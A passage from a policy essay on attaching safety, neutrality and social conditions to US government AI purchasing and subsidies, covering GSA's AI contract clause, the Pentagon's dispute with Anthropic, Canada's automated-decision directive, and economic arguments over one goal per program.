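Contractors can also give notice only of changes they know about. The coalition objected that a company reselling someone else's model often learns of changes only from published release notes. GSA may have made this worse when it settled a separate question about data protection. Nvidia had argued that the company that publishes an open model never touches the government's data and should not have to protect it. Its comment, quoted by Will, said that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed, and the final text requires contractors to pass the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That is sensible for data protection, but a safety clause would more naturally cover the developer, which is the company most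 likely to know that a model's guardrails have weakened. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may now owe the government no notice at all.

Contractors need not pass down the rules on foreign control for a "fully open" model, one whose developer publishes its weights, code and training data. The exception does not cover models with only public weights. This distinction makes some sense for security, since outsiders can inspect far more of a fully open model, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe to use.

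### Did the extra conditions cause the delay?

The clause took effect 227 days after GSA released the first draft, and about six months later than GSA first expected. In the meantime, agencies ordering through the catalog went without its data protections and safety notice, even though nobody had objected to the general idea of protecting government data. Critics of stacking conditions would predict roughly this outcome. The terms GSA rewrote or dropped were the foreign ban and the license, which had drawn much of the opposition in March.

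The data terms were controversial too. The coalition made nine objections to them, on subjects such as who owns an answer that draws on a contractor's private database, and raised others about deleting backup copies. Much of the June rewrite dealt with the clause's scope and with which companies in a supply chain had to comply, questions that any data clause would have had to settle. A clause limited to data protection might well have needed a second draft as well.

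GSA's procedure also added time. The agency had to extend its short first comment period. The two comment periods together lasted 75 days, about a third of the total, and GSA spent another 75 days between them writing the June version. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA explained that it sought more comment because of "the complexity of the issue", which could refer to the number of goals in the clause or to the difficulty of any one of them.

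The sequence shows that a clause with several goals took seven months, that GSA removed or weakened the terms least connected to data protection, and that the safety notice lost little of its wording. It does not show how much of that time each condition added. A comparison with a similar clause that had only one goal would settle that, but GSA did not write one. The delay was not entirely a loss for safety, since GSA used part of it to remove a license that would have let agencies override vendors' safety policies.

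### Neutrality after the GSA clause

The final text relieved critics of the neutrality duties. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the near disappearance of the phrase "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, expects the pared-back version to do much less harm, though its analyst Quinn Anex-Ries said it still leaves officials a little room to pressure a vendor. If asked, a contractor must hand over the methods it uses to test against the principles. GSA may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she could not define.

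GSA could not have dropped the goal altogether, because the July 2025 order still binds agencies. Three weeks after the final text appeared, the Pentagon put the same goal into its own purchasing. In an October 20 memo, John Tenaglia, who directs the department's contracting policy, reminded officials that compliance was mandatory and supplied three templates. According to Harper, the first helps the office that needs an AI system choose which disclosures to require, the second tells bidders which documents to submit, and the third provides contract language.

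The templates are more flexible than GSA's June draft. Military branches can adjust them to the risk of each purchase, and the guidance allows for resellers having less information than developers. The templates mostly require paperwork, whereas the department's cybersecurity certification can require an outside assessor to inspect a contractor's systems. The templates address truthfulness and neutrality, though some of what vendors submit may also be useful for judging safety. For example, a developer's system card usually reports dangerous capabilities along with bias. But if an official requests the card to check for political slant, the templates don't instruct them to act on the rest of it.

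In 2026, the government removed the neutrality goal from most of one contract clause and added it to another set of contracts within a month. To know whether a side condition has ended, an official has to check the order it is based on.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The license that GSA proposed in March resembled a demand that the Pentagon had already made of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In that dispute, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits on what its system could do, the opposite of the safety requirements discussed so far.

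Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the later court opinion.

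Pentagon officials argued that they did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, and that the law and military policy already governed both. They said Congress, the courts and the chain of command decide how the armed forces may use a weapon or a tool, and a supplier should not have a veto. The argument has some force. A commander who relies on a system needs to know that it will work when a mission takes a course the vendor did not anticipate, and voters can remove a government but not a company. If each vendor had its own list of forbidden uses, the department would also have to track which models it could use for which tasks.

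Amodei answered that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. Government agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of a person. Limiting the government to lawful uses would not prevent that. Anthropic's supporters can add that "lawful" depends partly on how the executive branch reads the law, often in classified settings where outsiders cannot check. A vendor's contract limit is crude, but it does not depend on how the buyer interprets the law.

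The Pentagon went beyond declining to buy from Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, on the same day GSA released its draft clause, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The exclusion covered contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems as well as the department's own use. All federal agencies also received an order to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

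The Defense Department relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the exclusion, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on September 25, 2026, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the statute. Judge Henderson dissented.

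On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. In its petition, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with a Northern California federal court's decision on a parallel designation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, similarly warns of more uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

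The exclusion was still in effect in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

The ruling matters for safety conditions regardless of which side is right about autonomous weapons. Before it, a vendor that refused a contract term risked losing that contract. If the ruling stands, a vendor that keeps a safety limit the Pentagon dislikes may also lose the business of other contractors that need the same model for defense work. The larger the government's share of a company's sales, directly or through other contractors, the stronger that threat. A small supplier would find it harder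 to refuse than Anthropic did.

The Pentagon objected to limits on the government's uses, which are a narrower category than testing or incident reporting, so the case does not prove that government buyers are hostile to safety terms in general. The June draft and the reported final text show that GSA gave up a similar license for its own contracts after vendors complained, and the seven-day notice remained. A department could insist on "any lawful use" and still demand extensive evidence that a model works as intended. In practice, limits on use are harder to separate from other safety terms, because some of a model's refusals protect the public from the user, which here is the government.

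### Canada's rule

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds most federal departments when they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. It applies whether the department built the system or bought it.

A department must first fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores the system from level I to level IV according to its possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests. Before launch, the department must test the data for unintended bias and, from level II upward, have qualified experts review the system. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. When the software is proprietary, the department must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, so it has to negotiate that right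 when it buys.

The directive requires more evidence for systems that could do more harm, while GSA's clause applies the same notice duty to a chatbot that drafts emails and one that helps decide benefit claims. The directive also places the main duty on the department, which knows what it will use the system for, while GSA's clause relies on a contractor that may know neither the model nor the use. Its weakness as a template for AI safety rules is that it covers decisions about individuals and leaves out national security systems, so it would not have applied to the dispute over Claude. It also does not require departments to check for a model's dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user write malware, because a benefits office has no reason to look for them.

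## The case for one program, one goal

Critics of stacking hold that a public program should stick to the goal that justified its funding, and that a government with other goals should pursue them by other means. The seven months GSA needed to settle one AI clause would not have surprised them. Ezra Klein's 2023 New York Times column, *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*, gave the complaint its nickname. Klein argues that an everything bagel is good because the baker stops after several toppings, and that Democrats in government often keep adding goals to a program.

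Klein's example of success is Tahanan, a San Francisco building with 145 studio apartments for chronically homeless people. Its developers finished it in three years for under $400,000 an apartment, while affordable housing in the city typically took six years or longer and cost $600,000 to $700,000 an apartment. Klein credits a $50 million gift from Charles and Helen Schwab, which let the developers avoid the rules attached to public money.

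Each of those rules has a sensible purpose. In 1984 the city began favoring contractors owned by women and minorities. After California voters banned such preferences in 1996, the city rewrote the rule to favor firms with less than $7 million in average annual revenue. That steers public housing away from large firms with a record of finishing on time, and leaves a few small contractors working on many projects at once. Tahanan's developers estimated that rules like these could add six to nine months and millions of dollars to a project. A separate city office reviews disabled access in buildings that already comply with federal disability law. If its inspectors find the door thresholds two centimeters off, residents may wait another couple of months to move in, and a missed financing deadline can cost $2 million.

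Tahanan is only one building, and it had other advantages. A 2017 state law let it get planning approval in four months, and a factory built most of the apartments. The estimated six to nine months would explain at most a quarter of the three years saved. The Schwabs' gift also carried conditions: the developers had to finish in under three years and for less than $400,000 an apartment. The example is stronger evidence against side conditions than against conditions in general, because the donors' terms only set a deadline and a cost limit for the main goal.

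Klein saw the same habit in the February 2023 funding notice for $39 billion in chip factory subsidies. Applicants had to prepare an "equity strategy" for recruiting disadvantaged workers, a plan to bring more women into construction, and a climate plan. The Commerce Department also asked how their supply chains would include small firms and firms owned by women, minorities and veterans. It strongly encouraged project labor agreements and looked for investment in local transit, housing and schools. Meanwhile the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was building a factory in Arizona, where construction could cost at least four times as much as in Taiwan.

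Klein wrote that many of these are good goals and that companies building such expensive factories "can figure out child care." He objects to the combined cost of the requirements. The economist Adam Ozimek told him that this combined cost might matter more for chips than for roads. If a highway costs too much, the government can spend more and still get a highway. A chip factory has to compete with factories abroad for customers, so costs it could bear one at a time may together make it fail. Klein adds that officials keep adding requirements and seldom remove any.

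Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, answered that the terms were mostly "nudges" that directly affected whether the factories would succeed. A new factory needed 7,000 to 9,000 workers, and almost nobody in the building trades was out of work, so companies would have to recruit women and think about child care. Klein accepted this reasoning for worker training but doubted that it could justify supplier diversity or community investment. Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025) goes further than Raimondo and argues that the conditions held back very few applicants.

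### One complaint, several remedies

Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* (2025) extends the complaint to American government in general. It argues, for instance, that the environmental laws that followed the postwar building boom now block clean energy projects. Washington Monthly lists the chip program conditions that the book singles out, including worker recruitment, child care and the climate plan. The magazine notes that the book omits a preference for applicants whose state and local governments had promised faster permits. That preference, like the Schwabs' deadline, served the main goal. Klein and Thompson also argue that populists gain support when government visibly fails, so the sponsors of a slow program can lose the power to pursue any of their goals.

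Oren Cass reached a similar view from the right. He is chief economist of American Compass, a conservative think tank that favors industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. Cass argued that any company that needed child care to hire construction workers could already offer it, so a mandate mainly burdens companies that see no need for it. He also worried about the reputation of industrial policy, because skeptics had long warned that it would turn into political spending and President Biden seemed determined to prove them right. If progressives keep using bipartisan programs for their own ends, Cass wrote, "conservatives will rightly refuse to create programs at all."

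That line appears in *National Conservatives Can't Wish Away Political Realities* (2023) by Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute. Bourne argues that Cass should have expected the add-ons, because Congress can pass a large bill only by giving something to each part of a coalition, and vague wording then lets officials add more. He also says the other party will run the program about half the time. Government AI purchasing supports that last point, since the Trump administration dropped several of its predecessor's conditions and added a requirement for ideological neutrality.

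Anne Krueger, a former chief economist of the World Bank, doubts that the government should subsidize chips at all and would rather see allies agree to produce and trade them together. Her article *America's industrial policy is counterproductive* (The Edge Malaysia, 2023) argues that if the government does subsidize chips, the conditions defeat the purpose. She says that requiring chipmakers to provide child care makes chips more expensive in an industry that already struggles with costs. Companies can offer child care in place of higher pay if workers want it, and Congress can require it for all working families. She also opposes requiring chipmakers to share unexpectedly high profits with the government, because a company that bears all of its losses but keeps only part of its gains will choose safer research or move risky research abroad. Defenders of profit-sharing see it as a fair return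 on the public's investment, so even people who want one goal per program can disagree about which conditions serve it.

*The Problem With the 'Abundance Agenda'* (2023), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the subsidy itself is a mistake, with or without conditions. It cites Sematech, a consortium of chipmakers that the federal government funded in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and says the consortium failed even though it had no child care mandate.

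### Goals and instruments

Economics has a rule, which Klein's column does not mention, about how many goals a government can reach with a given set of tools. Economists usually take a policy as known and calculate its results. Tinbergen's *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952) instead takes the desired results as known and solves for the policy. *The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011) states the rule that a government needs at least as many instruments as it has independent targets. The instruments must also be linearly independent, which means that none of them merely duplicates the effects of the others.

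Suppose a government subsidizes data centers and has two targets, 10 gigawatts of new capacity and 20,000 hours a year of independent model testing. The numbers here are invented, and they exaggerate the cost of testing to make its effect easy to see. With no policy at all, companies would build 2 gigawatts and pay for 10,000 hours. Each $1 billion of subsidy adds 2 gigawatts and, because companies then train more models, another 1,000 hours of testing. If *s* is the subsidy in billions of dollars, then:

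capacity = 2 + 2*s*

testing, in thousands of hours = 10 + *s*

No single subsidy amount meets both the capacity target and the testing target. A subsidy of $4 billion produces the right capacity but only 14,000 hours of testing. Reaching the target of 20,000 hours takes $10 billion, and at that level companies build 22 gigawatts, which is more than the capacity target.

Now the government also requires *r* thousand extra hours of testing. The work takes up staff and time, so each extra thousand hours costs one gigawatt:

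capacity = 2 + 2*s* − *r*

testing = 10 + *s* + *r*

With two unknowns, the equations have a solution, *s* = 6 and *r* = 4.

| Policy | Subsidy ($ billion) | Required extra testing (thousand hours) | Capacity (gigawatts) | Total testing (thousand hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy aimed at capacity | 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Subsidy aimed at testing | 10 | 0 | 22 | 20 |
| Testing required, subsidy unchanged | 4 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
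| Testing required, subsidy raised | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

The third row puts Klein's complaint into numbers. When officials add a requirement to a program whose budget Congress has already fixed, the program has less to spend on its main goal. In the fourth row, an extra $2 billion makes up the lost capacity, so a government can add the requirement and keep the capacity if it is willing to spend more.

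The rule is no obstacle when the targets move together. If the government wanted only 14,000 hours of testing, the $4 billion subsidy would deliver that along with the capacity. Raimondo made a similar claim about child care, saying it would help get the factories built. In the example, the equivalent claim would be that testing prevents accidents that would shut data centers down. If so, the minus sign before *r* could become a plus. Estevez (2023), in *Multi-Solving, Trade-Offs, and Conditionalities in Industrial Policy*, argues that how many goals are too many varies by case, and that policymakers should first find out which trade-offs are real.

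A condition can also be a separate instrument, as the testing requirement was, but only if it does something the existing instruments do not. If a tax credit attracted data centers in exactly the same way as the subsidy, the government would in effect have only one instrument.

The economist Henri Theil proposed that a government come as close as it can to its targets instead of having to hit them exactly. If the government in the example has only the subsidy and wants to minimize the sum of the squared misses, it should spend $5.2 billion. It then gets 12.4 gigawatts, which is above its target, and 15,200 hours of testing, which is below. An official who cares more about testing would give that miss more weight and spend more.

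Tinbergen's rule therefore supports only part of the case for one program, one goal. It calls for enough instruments, but not for a separate program for each goal, and the equations have the same solution whether the testing requirement is in the subsidy contract or in a statute. Tinbergen's *Problems of planning economic policy* (1998), an essay first published in 1959, criticizes governments for changing one instrument at a time in the belief that each can achieve a particular aim directly. Tinbergen wanted governments to set their instruments together.

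Klein's side also needs the premise that people run two simple programs better than one crowded program. One reason to believe it is that companies can react to a policy, and the rule, as Acocella and colleagues note, guarantees success only where the economy does not react. Companies have to obey a statute, but they can turn down a subsidy along with its conditions, and then the government gets neither the capacity nor the testing.

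### A safety law instead of a safety condition

Klein, Cass and Krueger wrote about chip factories, so applying their argument to AI safety takes some extrapolation. The January 2025 order on federal land is an obvious place to start. The White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) lists seven goals for the order in one sentence, with AI safety fourth, between clean energy and consumer prices.

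On the one-goal view, the order's requirement for model evaluations was bad for both data centers and safety. Developers would have had to sign another agreement before building, which gave them another reason to use private land instead. The evaluations would have covered only models at the federal sites, and they ended with the climate terms when President Trump revoked the order. A safety law could cover every developer of sufficiently powerful models, whoever paid for the computers, as the EU's AI Act does.

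One part of the argument about child care does not apply to AI testing. A company that skips child care suffers much of the harm itself, because it cannot hire some of the workers it needs, whereas a developer that skips testing may harm strangers. The developer's willingness to go without tests is therefore weak evidence that nobody needs them, which strengthens the case for requiring them. The risk to strangers also supports Krueger's preference for a general rule, because an untested model is just as dangerous when it runs on private land.

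But Congress may never pass the separate law, and officials who control only a subsidy will be tempted to use it for all their goals. Raimondo faced this problem with chips. When Klein asked why the program did not speed up environmental reviews or make it easier for skilled workers to immigrate, she replied that both needed Congress, and that in the meantime she had to carry out the plan she had.

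The record on AI gives this reply some force. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities. In practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. LawAI, a legal research institute, took the episode as proof that Congress urgently needed to write a law for such risks. An essay in Lawfare describes writers who call for narrow laws against AI catastrophes and then oppose each actual bill. LawAI has argued that such critics should reject a bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to think Congress will offer it. LawAI was defending state bills, but the same test applies to anyone who would remove a testing requirement from a subsidy and wait for a statute.

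Supporters of one goal can answer with Klein's argument that failing to choose among priorities is itself a choice. This implies that an administration that considers AI safety urgent should put its political effort into a safety bill. Cass's warning suggests that bundling makes such a bill harder to pass, because opponents learn to expect unrelated goals in every program. Supporters of one goal can also argue that an agency should not use a grant to impose a rule that Congress has declined to enact, although this objection does not apply if Congress writes the condition itself.

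They can also point out that separate laws sometimes pass. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful models, in 2024 but signed a narrower successor, SB 53, the next year. Anthropic supported SB 53 on the grounds that it would formalize what Anthropic and other AI companies already did, according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. New York has enacted its own law, the RAISE Act. These laws mostly require disclosure and incident reports, so they do not replace an agreement that lets the government evaluate models itself.

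A standalone safety bill still has to win votes, and some opponents of bundling will not support it. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* criticized SB 1047, which pursued little besides safety. Cass and Krueger object to where officials put a requirement, so moving it into its own law would meet their objection, but it would not satisfy critics who oppose the requirement itself.

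## The case for making public money buy wider benefits

Cass and Krueger would put each social requirement in its own law. Defenders of side conditions answer that a government has its best chance to change a company's behavior when the company is asking for money. They see a subsidy as a deal in which the public pays a company to do something it would not otherwise have done.

The economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik (2026) set out the theory behind this view in *Industrial policy with conditionalities*. They say a subsidy carries a condition only when the government also asks for something the company would normally count as a cost, such as training workers or cutting emissions. An export subsidy that leads a company to export more does not qualify, because the company is only doing what the government pays for. They treat the extra benefits as part of the reason to spend the money,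 though critics would call many of these requirements side conditions. Mazzucato and Rodrik sort conditions into four types.

| Type | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Make the product widely available at a fair price | AstraZeneca sold its COVID-19 vaccine without profit during the pandemic |
| Direction | Steer its work toward a social goal | Germany's public bank KfW forgives part of a building loan if the building meets an energy standard |
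| Profit sharing | Give the government part of its gains | Israel collects royalties, starting at 3 percent of sales, on products that grew out of its research grants |
| Reinvestment | Put money back into production, research or training | US chip companies may not spend their grants on buying back shares |

President Biden's January 2025 order on using federal land for AI data centers included conditions of the first two types, covering spare computing power for startups and clean power. A requirement to test models would count as a condition on direction.

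The Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine is one of the strongest examples for supporters of attaching conditions to public money. In 2020 the British government pledged £65.5 million toward the vaccine on the condition that AstraZeneca make no profit from it during the pandemic. Officials also ordered 100 million doses before anyone knew whether it worked, and they could not get the money back if it failed. In return for carrying much of the risk, the public got a low price and the right to give surplus doses to other countries. By April 2022 AstraZeneca and its partners had distributed more than 2.6 billion doses to over 170 countries, for less than Pfizer and Moderna charged.

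This example supports attaching one clear condition better than it supports stacking several. It also doesn't show what AstraZeneca would have charged without the condition, because Mazzucato and Rodrik describe their cases and do not estimate causal effects. They warn that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation, and they advise governments to set a direction and let companies work out how to get there, most of which Klein could agree with.

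### Who keeps the gain

If a company would have built its factory anyway, a subsidy without terms only makes its shareholders richer. Jacobin's *The Return of Industrial Policy* (2026) argues from the left that public money flows to private profit unless workers have the power to discipline companies. Joel Dodge of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research group, recounts in Washington Monthly that Senator Bernie Sanders objected to the chip bill on similar grounds in 2022. Sanders said the money would go to five companies that had made $70 billion in profit the year before, and he wanted the government to get shares, or rights to buy them, in return.

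The ban on spending chip grants on buybacks is weaker than it sounds, because money is interchangeable. A company that gets $35 million for a factory can spend $35 million of its own cash on its shares. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* cites BAE Systems, a defense company that won one of the first chip awards, worth $35 million, during a multibillion-dollar buyback program. In Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, an interview with three of the chip program's leaders, chief investment officer Todd Fisher defends this limited ban on the grounds that the program paid only 5 to 15 percent of the cost and companies had to keep their investors willing to pay the rest.

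The gain available to share depends on how carefully officials set the size of the subsidy. The chip office tried to give each project just enough to reach the rate of return the company required, though its director, Mike Schmidt, called this "as much art as science." An award of exactly the right size would leave no surplus to recover, so profit sharing works as insurance against paying too much. The argument is stronger for state sales tax exemptions, because a data center that meets the investment and job minimums gets the exemption whether or not it needs the help.

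In August 2025 the Trump administration went further and took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, mostly in exchange for chip grants. Fortune (2025) reports that the administration considered the chip law a giveaway and hoped to make a profit. But officials agreed to remove the profit-sharing and repayment terms on money Intel had already received, according to Notebookcheck. ChannelNews' *CHIPS Act Requirements for Intel Waived* reports that they also dropped some workforce requirements and most other restrictions, though Intel still may not use the grants for dividends or buybacks. Public ownership therefore replaced other conditions. A government that owns shares also has a financial reason to avoid conditions that raise the company's costs, which could matter if it took a similar stake in an AI developer.

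### Bargaining before the payment

A company has a reason to accept conditions before it receives public money. Afterward, a government that wants something more usually has to pass a law or offer more money. The companies that make the most advanced chips asked the chip office for about $75 billion and got about $25 billion. Where a company had already started building, the office paid a little toward the first factory in exchange for commitments to build a second and a third.

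In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Fisher contrasts this with a tax credit, which a company can claim for doing what it already planned. Because the office could grant or withhold money, it could press a company to build another factory or bring a particular technology to the United States. It also paid in stages as companies met milestones. Unpaid money gives the government leverage even after a deal, as with the Intel stake, which was funded partly by $5.7 billion in grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid.

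Most of what the office won in these talks served its main goal of more factories. A government that uses some of its leverage to get child care or clean power has less left to get a third factory. Defenders of stacking therefore have to show that the side conditions cost the company little or are worth some lost output.

Companies also bargain over subsidy terms. The leading chipmakers objected to draft contracts that gave officials wide discretion to stop or recall payments, and asked who would be running the office in ten years. A company that expects a future administration to change the terms will value the subsidy less and accept fewer conditions in return.

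Dodge argues that the federal government can demand more than a state can, because companies move between states more easily than between countries. When Amazon looked for a second headquarters in 2017, nearly 240 cities applied, and New York offered $3 billion in incentives. Residents and politicians objected to the secret talks and the tax breaks, and Amazon withdrew in February 2019. In August 2022 New York set up a $10 billion fund for chipmakers and required at least 500 jobs, lower emissions, training for low-income residents and prevailing wages for construction in return. Two months later Micron announced a $100 billion investment in the state.

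Dodge credits the conditions for the difference. But the chip fund was more than three times the size of Amazon's package, and Micron could also seek federal money, so the comparison doesn't show whether the conditions or the larger subsidy mattered. The Amazon case is better evidence that voters may reject a subsidy with few visible benefits, which is part of the argument that wider benefits build a coalition for a program.

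A government can pressure a company with more than money. Schmidt recalls negotiating with a company that also had business before the Commerce Department's export control office. Linking the two would have made it easier to get the investment he wanted, but the department's general counsel said, "We don't do that." The Pentagon crossed a similar line in its dispute with Anthropic. *The political economy of conditionality and the new industrial policy* (Bulfone, Ergen and Maggor, 2024) argues that whether governments attach conditions at all depends mainly on politics and economic power, and only secondarily on good design.

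### Side goals that serve the main one

Dodge's main complaint is that Klein and other critics treated preparations for building factories as social policy. TSMC delayed production at its Arizona factory in 2023 partly because it could not find enough skilled workers, so a plan to recruit and train more of them helped get factories running. To attract staff, Micron was building a day care center across from its Idaho headquarters and had bought land for another in New York. Environmental planning mattered for similar reasons. A typical chip factory uses as much water each day as about 30,000 households, and Micron chose New York over Texas partly because New York's water supply was more reliable.

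These examples are good evidence that child care and water planning help chipmakers, but weaker evidence for requiring them. Mazzucato and Rodrik first test whether a condition led the company to do something it would not have done otherwise. Micron's day care appears to fail that test, as Cass's argument would predict. Dodge's better answer is that officials were checking whether applicants had prepared for foreseeable problems. Even if a well-run company can write a plan at almost no cost, requiring one can reveal applicants that have not thought about where their workers will come from.

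Dodge also notes that about 600 companies expressed interest in the chip program and asked for at least $70 billion, nearly double the amount available. The conditions did not deter companies in general. However, a company that finds the conditions expensive can still apply and ask for a larger grant, so the number of applicants does not show that the conditions cost nothing.

Dodge concedes that too many conditions can stifle a project, and says the question is how many to attach and which ones. Dodge thinks the easiest to defend are those that copy an industry's own best practices, but would also keep some that shareholders dislike, such as profit sharing.

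Felicia Wong, who led the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, defended conditions even if they reduce output. In Marketplace's *Biden administration makes a long-term bet with its CHIPS plan*, the interviewer asked whether the conditions might leave the country with ten bridges instead of twelve. Wong replied that counting only the bridges was the wrong measure, because the program was also meant to produce good jobs and revive neglected places. Her answer is consistent, but it makes the program harder to judge. If officials can count ten bridges and vaguer community benefits as success, they need to say beforehand how large those benefits must be to make up for the two missing bridges.

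### AI Now's conditions for AI investment

AI Now takes the most demanding version of this position on AI. It would attach a single set of conditions to every kind of federal support for data centers, including grants, loans, tax breaks and faster permits. The table sorts the main conditions as a critic who wanted more computing capacity might.

| Condition | Link to building data centers | Would a critic call it unrelated? |
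|---|---|---|
| Pay the full cost of electricity service, including new transmission | Protects neighbors' bills and may reduce local opposition | Probably not |
| Renewable power at every hour; no oil, gas or nuclear | The site needs more power, but not from a particular source | The choice of source, yes |
| No diesel generators | May ease local consent, but the site needs other backup power | Yes |
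| Direct hiring, neutrality toward unions, a living wage, health insurance and child care | May help recruit a small permanent staff | Mostly |
| No share buybacks for a set period | Keeps cash in the company, though not necessarily in data centers | Partly |
| No executive pay above $5 million until strong rules on data centers are in place | None obvious | Yes |
| No federal approvals that bypass state and local ones | Slows construction | Yes, and would call it harmful |

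The ban on nuclear power is the hardest to justify as a climate measure, since nuclear plants emit almost no carbon and can run at night. AI Now evidently objects to nuclear power for other reasons.

None of the conditions concerns the safety of AI models. The only heading that mentions safety covers working conditions, such as adequate break rooms. In its separate proposals for federal land, AI Now would ban research for weapons, predictive policing and immigration enforcement at the sites. Those bans would address some harms from AI by limiting how the computers are used, but they would not require anyone to test a model or report an incident.

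AI Now's enforcement rules would still be useful for a safety requirement. A company that broke a condition would automatically have to repay a proportionate share of the aid, and officials would have to check its claims against independent records, such as payroll data from unemployment insurance. Officials could not apply the second rule directly to model testing, because no public agency already collects records of how a private model behaves. They would need an outside evaluator with access to the model.

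AI Now also differs in purpose from Mazzucato and Rodrik, who want conditions to make industrial policy work better. AI Now would rather repeal the subsidies, and it says the conditions should not become an excuse for new funding. If a developer turns the money down because of the conditions, Mazzucato and Rodrik's approach has failed, but under AI Now's approach the public has saved money.

### When a company can refuse

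How far a company's freedom to turn down a subsidy weakens these proposals depends on what else the company could do. Let *S* be the value of the government's offer to the company, *C* the cost of the conditions, and *G* the amount by which the company's best alternative beats the same project without the offer. The company accepts if

*S* − *C* ≥ *G*

so the conditions can cost it at most *S* − *G*.

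Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker would earn $4 billion more from a factory in Taiwan than from an unsubsidized one in Arizona. A $5 billion US subsidy would still attract the factory if its conditions cost the company less than $1 billion. If Taiwan then raised its own offer by $2 billion, the United States would lose the factory even with no conditions.

The chip office faced this problem. TSMC could build more factories in Taiwan, and Micron had sites in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan. When Schmidt asked a TSMC lawyer how the US contract compared with Japan's, the lawyer said there was no contract with Japan, and that the company just sent evidence of its investment and got the money. Schmidt thought this probably understated Japan's requirements. A chipmaker could also turn down a US grant and still claim the separate 25 percent tax credit, which made refusing cheaper. Even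 so, all the leading companies eventually signed, so credible alternatives limit the conditions a government can impose but don't prevent it from imposing any.

A data center developer that is short of power and permits is in a weaker bargaining position. Suppose federal land would let it open two years sooner, the earlier opening is worth $5 billion, and its best private site is otherwise just as good. Then *G* is zero, and the developer should accept conditions that cost up to $5 billion. If a private site could open only a few months later than the federal one, that limit would be much lower. States that compete for data centers with tax exemptions lower it further. Chip officials have described their negotiations in detail, but the land program has produced no comparable account, so the developer's weakness is a reasonable inference rather than a finding. The surplus power planned for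 Paducah is consistent with that inference.

The kind of condition matters as well as its cost. A developer that comes to the government for power and quick permits will care most about conditions that take those away. AI Now's energy rules would exclude the gas plants that NextEra plans at Paducah, and its rule on local approval would remove the faster permits. Together they would cut *S* as well as raise *C*. Requiring the developer to let the government test its models would take staff time but little power and no permits, so a government could add that condition to this bargain with much less risk of refusal.

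## The case for conditions tied to safety and security alone

A middle position holds that a government that pays for an activity, or removes obstacles to it, shares responsibility for the damage the activity does to other people. The government should therefore make the recipient limit that damage, but it should not use the support to pursue unrelated goals. On this view, a government can require a subsidized data center to guard model weights, because the subsidy helps create weights worth stealing, but it should not require the data center to provide child care, which would not limit such damage.

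In early 2025, the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, published the most detailed AI proposal of this kind, a plan for Special Compute Zones.

### Special Compute Zones

A zone would be a region of the United States where the federal government helps companies build training clusters, which are groups of linked computers that work on the same model. Each cluster would be at least 5 gigawatts, about fifty times the size of the largest then running. The whole campus planned for Paducah comes to 1.8 gigawatts.

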